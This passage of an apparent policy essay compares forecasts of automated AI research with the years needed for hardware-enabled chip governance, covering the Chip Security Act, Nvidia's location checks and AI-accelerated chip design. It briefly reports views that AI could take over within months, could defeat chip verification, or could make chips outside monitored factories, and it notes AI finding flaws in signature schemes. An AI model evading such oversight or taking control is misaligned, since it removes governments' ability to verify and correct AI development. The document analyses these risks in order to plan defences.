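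Much of this disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to build better AI quickly, so they put the two milestones close together. Others think the second step could be slow. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their argument that AI companies would still need data from fields outside AI research, and that automated researchers can't produce this data by themselves. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also described reasons to think that automated AI research would transform the economy, but noted that some people doubt its effects would be so dramatic.

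The panel also answered six months before the evidence that changed many forecasters' minds in November, and some of its short-term forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but we can't tell from 18 months of forecasts who is right about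 2050.

Individual panellists are also very unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between them.

### The evidence for 2027

The November forecasts rely heavily on a study of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

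According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

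They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
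| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 |

The methods are not independent, because they all rely on the same recent surge and much of the data comes from one company. Several leave out further speed-up from automation, so the progress they predict may be too slow. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The full model also has a poor record of predicting how much AI speeds up progress. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would be 1.7 times in November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the error.

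The study has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

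These forecasts can change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Eli Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070. Less than three months later, he expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

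The group has overestimated the pace of AI progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

### How much faster are the researchers?

To double the pace of AI progress, AI has to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

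1. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and the growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where research labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
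3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra says that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli doubts that staff are that much faster. Under the same kind of model, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. But when OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make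 overall progress 10% to 12% faster. However, this comparison excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's, so the true figure for Anthropic could be much higher.

If AI contributes less than METR thinks, something else has to explain the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic has greatly increased its computing power for experiments. In one model, twice the usual amount would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If this explains the acceleration, limited computing power could also slow later progress, and extending the recent trend as if AI were driving it would give dates that are too early.

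### What AI can and can't do in a research lab

OpenAI has published more detail about what its AI agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from 18 November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
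|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The trend supports short timelines, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But people still had to help with almost two-thirds of those tasks, and a whole research project takes far longer than eight hours. Researchers may also hand over the tasks they think agents can do.

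OpenAI said in an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision, so it is an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. Todd found that the developments company leaders predict in the short term can take up to three times as long as they expect, and a delay of that size would move the date to March 2031. OpenAI also warned that overall progress was unlikely to keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

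In the same September report, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people make those decisions. To replace all the human researchers, however, AI would have to make those decisions well, and it may be hard to tell when it can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

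On this evidence, premise 1 is plausible if it refers to automated AI research. Even Tadepalli, who argues against superintelligence in 2027, does not argue that automated research will arrive only after 2030. But the 2027 date is uncertain, because the case for it depends heavily on one company's redacted data. If premise 1 refers to AI that can outperform professionals across the economy, most of the expert panel would reject it.

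### Which milestone sets the deadline

A governance feature has to be ready while people can still act on the information it provides. The ideal deadline is therefore what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Nobody can know that date in advance, so governments need a milestone they can forecast.

For a treaty or a limit on training runs, the best milestone to plan around is automated AI research. AI could improve much faster from then on, leaving governments less time to negotiate and install anything. Forecasters have also defined this milestone precisely enough to forecast when it will happen. Planning around it may prove too cautious if progress stays slow afterwards, but at worst a government would have its chip features early.

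The arrival of the first system able to cause a catastrophe is closer to what governments want to prevent, but it is hard to plan around because it depends on the system's safeguards and who has access, as well as its abilities. Such a system could also arrive before AI can automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. If so, only existing measures could help.

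Limits on AI development would need to be in place before AI has wide economic effects, because by then developers would already have built the systems that cause them. The timing of those effects is a better guide for rules about how businesses use AI. Export controls have no single deadline, because a location check can catch smugglers as soon as it works.

The choice of milestone can change one forecaster's deadline considerably. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for an automated coder and about the end of 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, a difference of a year. For someone who expects a slow second step, the difference is much larger. Suppose a forecaster expects:

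- a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028;
- AI that outperforms experts in other fields five years later, in mid-2033, after companies have collected the data to train it;
- wide economic effects three years after that, in mid-2036, once businesses have adopted it.

By the first deadline, a firmware licence begun in January 2027 could be ready in the best case, but the network-card retrofit would miss it by at least six months. New chips with the feature would supply at most about 37% of computing power, even if the redesign took only one year. By the second deadline, the retrofit would have been ready for at least two years, and new chips could supply about 90% of computing power even if the redesign took four years. The forecaster's view of AI progress is the same in both cases.

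If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even the firmware licence would probably miss the first deadline, because it would arrive in January 2028 at the earliest. Governments would then have to rely on inspections and on the location checks that Nvidia already offers.

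## How long lawmakers and chip firms take

Most of Nvidia's customers can still decline its location checks. To make such checks compulsory, a government has to pass a law, write the rules and get firms to comply. The four to eight years in Premise 3 don't include the time these steps take, so the total will be longer if firms wait for a legal obligation before they start designing a chip.

The US Chip Security Act, a bill to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, was not yet law 19 months after its introduction in May 2025. The delay came even though the bill had advanced easily by the standards of Congress and would require much less than an operating licence or an off-switch. American Compass, a conservative think tank, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

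### How the deadlines grew

The bill's deadlines run from enactment, the day it becomes law, and they have become longer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original bill with the version that the committee approved:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Firms must report chips that fail a check | Within 180 days | Within one year |
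| The Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association (the trade group for US chipmakers), caused the change. That may be right, but an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 had already set the longer first deadline of one year, seven months before the association publicly opposed the bill.

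The requirement itself also became looser. The August 2025 text called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The March 2026 version calls for one that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, and firms could do that in several ways. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a text offered in June for the House defence bill, lists these:

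- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company or another trusted firm that keeps continuous control of them;
- timed signals between the chip and a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can give significant confidence.

Only the timed signals require a chip governance feature. If Commerce accepts audits and declarations, the law could take effect on schedule without adding location verification to any chip. The audits may also be weak. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could move the evidence beforehand.

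Huizenga's June text is less strict than the March version in two other ways. Commerce may require firms to report failed checks but no longer has to. The March version also applied the main requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text applies it only as far as Commerce itself recommends.

### The calendar if the bill passes this winter

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of changes to the defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. That tied it to unrelated disputes, as Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war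 in Iran.

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the chip bill in the defence bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that the leaders could release the defence bill within days.

The Chip Security Act will probably become law this winter, but its final wording is not yet public and Congress still has to vote. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, faced opposition late in the process in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove it from that year's defence bill.

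If the final version keeps the deadlines in Huizenga's text, the calendar looks like this:

| Step | Time after enactment | Enacted 31 December 2026 | Enacted 28 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 | 26 September 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 | 25 November 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year | 31 December 2027 | 28 February 2028 |
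| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 | 28 February 2029 |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that assessment | 4 years | 31 December 2030 | 28 February 2031 |

With the original 180-day deadline, a law enacted on 31 December 2026 would take effect for exported chips by 29 June 2027, so the longer deadline adds six months. The wait in Congress has caused a longer delay. If a bill with the one-year deadline had become law in December 2025, the requirement would be due this month.

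The stronger mechanisms could come even later than the table shows. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to repeat its assessment in each of the three years after the first. If Commerce first identified a mechanism in the last assessment, at the end of 2031, it could apparently wait until the end of 2033 to require it.

A stronger mechanism might also need a new chip. Suppose Commerce identifies one at the end of 2028 and requires it at the end of 2030. On Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, the dates by which new chips would displace older ones depend on when firms begin:

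- **If firms start when Commerce identifies the mechanism**, displacement comes between September 2032 and November 2036.
- **If firms wait until Commerce requires it**, displacement comes between September 2034 and November 2038.

Because Commerce may never require the mechanism, a firm that starts early risks paying for an unnecessary redesign. The change from "shall" to "may" could therefore delay new chips even if Commerce eventually requires the mechanism.

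### What the law would not require

The Act would do little to speed up the features that a treaty needs. Huizenga's text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which restricts a chip to a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to apply any of the Act's rules to chips in the United States. Commerce might be free to go further on its own, but companies would have an argument against it.

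The limit on hardware changes matters least for stopping smuggling, because timed signals can work through firmware. Leaving out chips in the United States matters more for a treaty, because a rival would want to verify what happens in American data centres.

Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether if it found that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security. It would also have to show that its other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that escape the rules. It would give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The case for a waiver would be hard to make while Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's, but it could become easier if Chinese production grows quickly.

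The Commerce Department may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not have to. Rehman wants Congress to make this compulsory because inspectors could use the records to verify a later treaty. But the records would not include chips in the United States or those that Huawei makes and uses in China.

A US law requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips would need another bill. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce one in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), under his bill a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

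Suppose Foster's bill also depends on the annual defence bill and gives Commerce a year to write the rules. If it passes in December 2027, the requirement takes effect by December 2028. If it misses that chance, as the Chip Security Act did in 2025, the deadline moves to December 2029. Petrie estimates that the engineering would take a year at best, so the firmware could be ready well before anyone had to use it.

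### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Lawmakers had said when they introduced the bill that the technology already existed.

In November, Foster gave *MIT Technology Review* an account that supports the lawmakers. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster had discussed the technical details with representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association. Foster said they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

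Foster has an interest in the bill, and an unrecorded remark is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought location checks were infeasible.

The association's argument that the technology is untested is stronger. Researchers have demonstrated timed signals and simulated their use, but a national system would have to handle millions of chips and owners who try to cheat. Location accuracy is also limited to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it could be unclear which side of a border a site is on.

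However, the bill does not depend on timed signals. The June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and a company that can't get the signals to work might be able to use audits instead. The feasibility objection is therefore much weaker against the current bill than against one that required location verification on every chip. But the date limit also means that Commerce might not be able to use a better technique invented in 2027 until it sets the stronger requirements.

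### Why firms might comply early

Supporters of the bill mainly cite national security. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who says that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, China will find it increasingly hard to replace each smuggled chip with one of its own. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

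The bill could also benefit chip firms. The 2025 text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to more countries. Huizenga's text requires Commerce's first report to include any such changes the department recommends.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the Nvidia partner International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that new export rules would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks. A faster approval process for chips with location checks could address both points and give firms a reason to act before the legal deadline.

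Nvidia has further to go than its announcement might suggest. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Nvidia gave no start date for its new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia also said in its announcement that it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. These checks resemble the audits that the bill would accept, so Nvidia might meet part of the bill's requirement without putting its software on every exported chip.

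### Deadlines that exceed some people's timelines

Rehman complains that some of the bill's time limits are "longer than my AI timelines", and doubts that humanity will survive until December 2027, when the basic mechanisms are due. The worry about timing is reasonable if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because the first requirement might not take effect until afterwards. If such a system arrives in mid-2028, the requirement would have applied to exporters for about six months by then. A requirement for stronger mechanisms that took effect at the end of 2030 would fall at the very end of the window in premise 1, before firms had replaced any older chips.

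Rehman also gives the best reply, that the deadlines are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner, and urges Americans to press for that. This is legally correct, but Huizenga's text still requires Commerce to consult the public, report to Congress, publish proposed rules and ask for comments before it issues a final rule. If Commerce spent 60 days on each of three stages (the report, the proposed rules and the final rule), it could finish by the end of June 2027, which would recover the six months that the longer deadline added.

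Commerce could also assess stronger mechanisms early and require them immediately. This might save years for a firmware measure. If a mechanism needs a new chip, designers could start sooner, but they would still need one to four years for the redesign.

### How fast governments and firms have moved under pressure

Commerce recently moved much faster than the bill requires. On 16 November, its export control agency, BIS, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. The rule took effect three days later. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 93 days after the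 announcement.

BIS could do this so quickly because it issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Chip Security Act, at least in Huizenga's version, would not allow that for its first requirement, because Commerce would have to publish proposed rules first. Moving this quickly may also weaken a rule's legal basis. Nvidia has asked Congress to pass a law explicitly authorising the new rule, which suggests that the rule's current legal basis could be firmer.

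Nvidia has also changed its position quickly. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the measures of 30 November as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. They came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and now claimed to support it.

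So political pressure can shorten months of argument to weeks when the measure is a licence requirement or existing software. These cases are much weaker evidence about hardware, because BIS did not need anyone to invent or build anything, and Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence a year earlier. After a similar scare, Congress could require a new chip just as quickly, but engineers would only then be starting work on it.

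## Whether AI can shorten the lead time

After a scare, engineers would start a new chip from scratch, but AI might help them finish sooner. The four-to-eight-year lead time in premise 3 is based on how chip firms worked in the past. If AI improves fast enough to become transformative by 2030, that progress should also speed up chip design. Lead times would then be shortest when timelines are shortest, which would weaken the "too late" argument.

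AI is already making chip design faster. It does much less to speed up manufacturing or to shorten the years it takes for new chips to make up most of those in use.

### The stages of a chip project

A chip project begins with a specification of what the chip has to do. Engineers write the logic as code that describes circuits, verify that it matches the specification, and turn it into a physical layout of components and wires. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the chip, a packaging plant joins it to its memory, and engineers test it before data centres install it.

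*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that getting to tape-out takes 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million, even for teams of hundreds that usually start from an existing design. Mistakes are expensive because engineers can't patch a circuit the way they patch software. A serious mistake can require new masks, the templates factories use to print circuits, and a set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million.

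Few firms publish how long each stage takes. The best recent record is for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run trained models. The table combines dates from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) with OpenAI's (2026) figure of nine months for the main design work. The last row is Epoch AI's general estimate.

| Stage | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early planning | Thinking | About 7 months from mid-2024 |
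| Logic design, verification and layout | Mostly thinking, with long computer simulations | 9 months, to November 2025 |
| Fabrication and packaging | Physical | About 6 months, to May 2026 |
| Testing and corrections | Both | Unfinished in late August 2026, after 3 months |
| Volume production | Physical | Throughout 2027, mostly at the end |
| Installation | Physical | 3 to 6 months after sale |

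On this schedule, most of the chips will come out about 25 months after tape-out, which followed 16 months of work. Broadcom's chief executive expects full production later, in the first half of 2028, according to the news site Forkast. So even if AI had done all the work before tape-out instantly, volume production would still have been about two years away.

This was OpenAI's first chip, and Nvidia is faster. Nvidia's Rubin chip taped out in October 2025, and the first systems began shipping about ten months later.

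### How much a speed-up can save

Suppose AI makes a share s of the schedule k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The new total is the old total multiplied by:

(1 − s) + s/k

If AI does 60% of the work on a 36-month project five times as fast (s = 0.6, k = 5), that share falls from 21.6 months to 4.3. The other 14.4 months stay the same, so the project takes 18.7 months. However large k is, the project can never take less than 14.4 months.

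The table shows how many months the same project would take with other values.

| Share that AI can speed up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28.8 | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| 60% | 25.2 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 13.0 | 7.2 |

The time saved depends heavily on s, the share of the work that AI can speed up. Speeding up 80% of the work fivefold saves more time than doing 60% of it instantly. The consultancy Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip. Adding Rubin's ten months from tape-out to first shipments gives a total of 28 to 34 months, of which 64% to 71% comes before tape-out.

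Some of that time goes to running simulations rather than thinking, though. Nvidia's engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*. AI agents can choose better tests and read the results faster, but the simulations still take time to run. AI can also help engineers test a chip after it comes back from the factory. A share of 60% is therefore a reasonable guess for the time to first shipment.

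### AI chip design before 2026

Early claims about AI in chip design were controversial. In 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google published a paper in *Nature* on a method, later named AlphaChip, that learned where to place the large blocks on a chip. They reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has since used it for several generations of its AI chips.

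But in 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that older algorithms and commercial software often did better than AlphaChip. Google's team replied that the critics hadn't first trained it on earlier designs and had given it too little computing power. Even if Google was right, AlphaChip speeds up only part of the project. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design, lists it among tools for the back end, the work that comes after engineers have written the logic.

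AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, could change the logic itself. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that experts had already heavily optimised. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming AI chip. The edit was small, and people still designed the rest of the chip.

### Whole chips, but small ones

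In 2026, AI agents began to design whole chips. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and it produced a layout ready for manufacture in 12 hours. The processor performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The agent used "many tens of billions of tokens", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

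By May, a newer version of the agent had spent 80 hours building VerTQ, a circuit that speeds up part of running a language model and has 5,129 arithmetic units. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that a system from the start-up Architect Labs designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects.

These designs are far from a leading AI chip. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a programmable chip that can imitate a design without the design being manufactured. For VerTQ, the agent produced an FPGA layout but tested the design only in simulation. VerTQ would cover about 6 square millimetres, while Jalapeño's main die covers roughly 800 square millimetres, about the most that chipmaking machines can print. When *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) was published, Frostbite, a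 new type of processor designed by AI agents, also had results only from tests before manufacture.

VerTQ's designers also told the agent to skip error handling. A governance feature needs it because attackers cause errors on purpose, for example by disturbing a chip's supply voltage.

Two of the agent's other designs are closer to what governance needs. One is an encryption circuit that would handle over 400 gigabits per second if made with a 7-nanometre process. A network card that checks AI chips would need fast encryption like this. The other design adds a function to an existing network switch, which is relevant because most governance features have to fit into an existing design. However, the agent needed much more detailed instructions for the switch than it typically does for new designs.

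### Faster work on leading chips

The best evidence for leading chips is Jalapeño, which went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind, and *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) puts it at half the usual time. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has described running hundreds of agents overnight to verify circuits, fix their timing and shrink them.

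It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, and Futurum Group points out that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging. If OpenAI develops its next chip just as quickly, the case that AI saved time will be stronger. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so it is weaker evidence about the chips that a limit on training runs would target.

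OpenAI's models have also worked on designs for Nvidia's competitor AMD. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports an improvement of up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this took less than five months instead of the usual year or so, which would make the work at least 2.4 times as fast. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. But the changes improve existing circuits, which doesn't necessarily mean the chips will launch earlier.

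Other firms may soon have similar help. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), in an article for investors, claims that AI is already cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to under a year.

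A two- to threefold speed-up is therefore plausible for the work before tape-out. A fivefold speed-up would need further progress, or a project better suited to AI than most.

### The deadline moves too

Even a fivefold speed-up shortens the total lead time much less than it shortens the project. If a three-year redesign begins in January 2027 and AI cuts it to 18.7 months, the first chips ship in late July 2028 instead of January 2030. If computing power doubles every nine months, coverage reaches 50% in April 2029 instead of October 2030.

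But the new chips still take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace old ones in frontier development. So although AI nearly halves the project's length, it cuts the total lead time by only a fifth to a quarter, from 5.7–6.9 years to 4.3–5.5 years.

AI makes the fastest redesign schedule more plausible, but it can't shorten it much. Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate for a redesign is one year. If tape-out to shipment takes ten months, as it did for Rubin, only two months remain for everything else.

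Meanwhile, faster AI progress also brings the deadline forward. Consider two hypothetical cases in which work starts in January 2027:

- **Slower AI progress:** The redesign takes 36 months, and AI automates AI research in mid-2030. The first chips ship six months before that and supply about 37% of computing power by the deadline.
- **Faster AI progress:** The redesign takes 18.7 months, and AI automates AI research in mid-2028. The first chips ship about three weeks too late.

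In the faster case, the deadline comes two years earlier, but the chips ship only about 17 months earlier. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the chips would ship in mid-March 2028 and supply only about 24% of computing power by the deadline. AI can save at most 21.6 months on this project, so if it brings the deadline forward by more than that, the chips will have less time to spread before the deadline.

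The best AI may also come too late to help much. A project that starts in January 2027 would do most of its specification and logic design with the AI available that year. If a much better model comes out in 2028, the chip may already be in the factory.

### Firmware has more to gain

Firmware doesn't need a factory, so AI could speed up a larger share of the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Converting about 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

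AI can also write low-level code. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, with AI's help, the company's engineers got three additional models running well on the new chip within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

Petrie estimated that a fairly robust firmware licence would take six months to develop. If 80% of that time is writing and testing code, and AI makes this work five times as fast, development would take just over two months.

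This is probably too optimistic. Sumner had a working program to compare the new version with, while a firmware licence would be new and would have to withstand people trying to break it. Manufacturers would also want to test it slowly on customers' equipment, because a faulty update could shut down thousands of chips.

Legislation might delay a firmware licence more than engineering does. If manufacturers wait for Foster's planned bill, cutting four months from the programming would not bring the licence into use any sooner unless Congress moved unusually fast.

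### Attackers get faster as well

AI can also find flaws in governance features. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found a serious weakness in a proposed digital signature standard. The proposal had survived two years of expert review.

Operating licences, firmware checks and location verification all rely on digital signatures. Nobody had deployed the proposed standard, and the attack doesn't break the signatures that chips use today. But two years without a known attack is now weaker evidence that a design is safe.

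In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart consider whether verification could survive highly capable AI. They think many current proposals would probably fail, because researchers are designing them for today's attackers. At present, only a few states can mount an operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If AI matched human experts, a state's top-priority operation might be equivalent to something more like 100,000 experts. They think designing defences against superintelligent AI now is probably futile. Such a system might even invent a way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors monitor.

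They also point out that AI could strengthen some verification methods, but that hardware is slow to replace. Suppose every new chip has a governance feature, and a year after the first ones ship, AI finds a flaw in its circuits. A corrected chip takes another 19 months, and manufacturers keep selling the flawed one in the meantime. By the time the corrected chip ships, about 91% of the world's computing power will have the flawed feature, which might not work. Manufacturers could fix a flaw in firmware much sooner, at least on chips whose owners install the update.

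Designers can use AI to look for these flaws before a chip goes to the factory. The system that designed Redwood also did formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a circuit matches its specification. This can rule out many logic errors, but not every physical attack.

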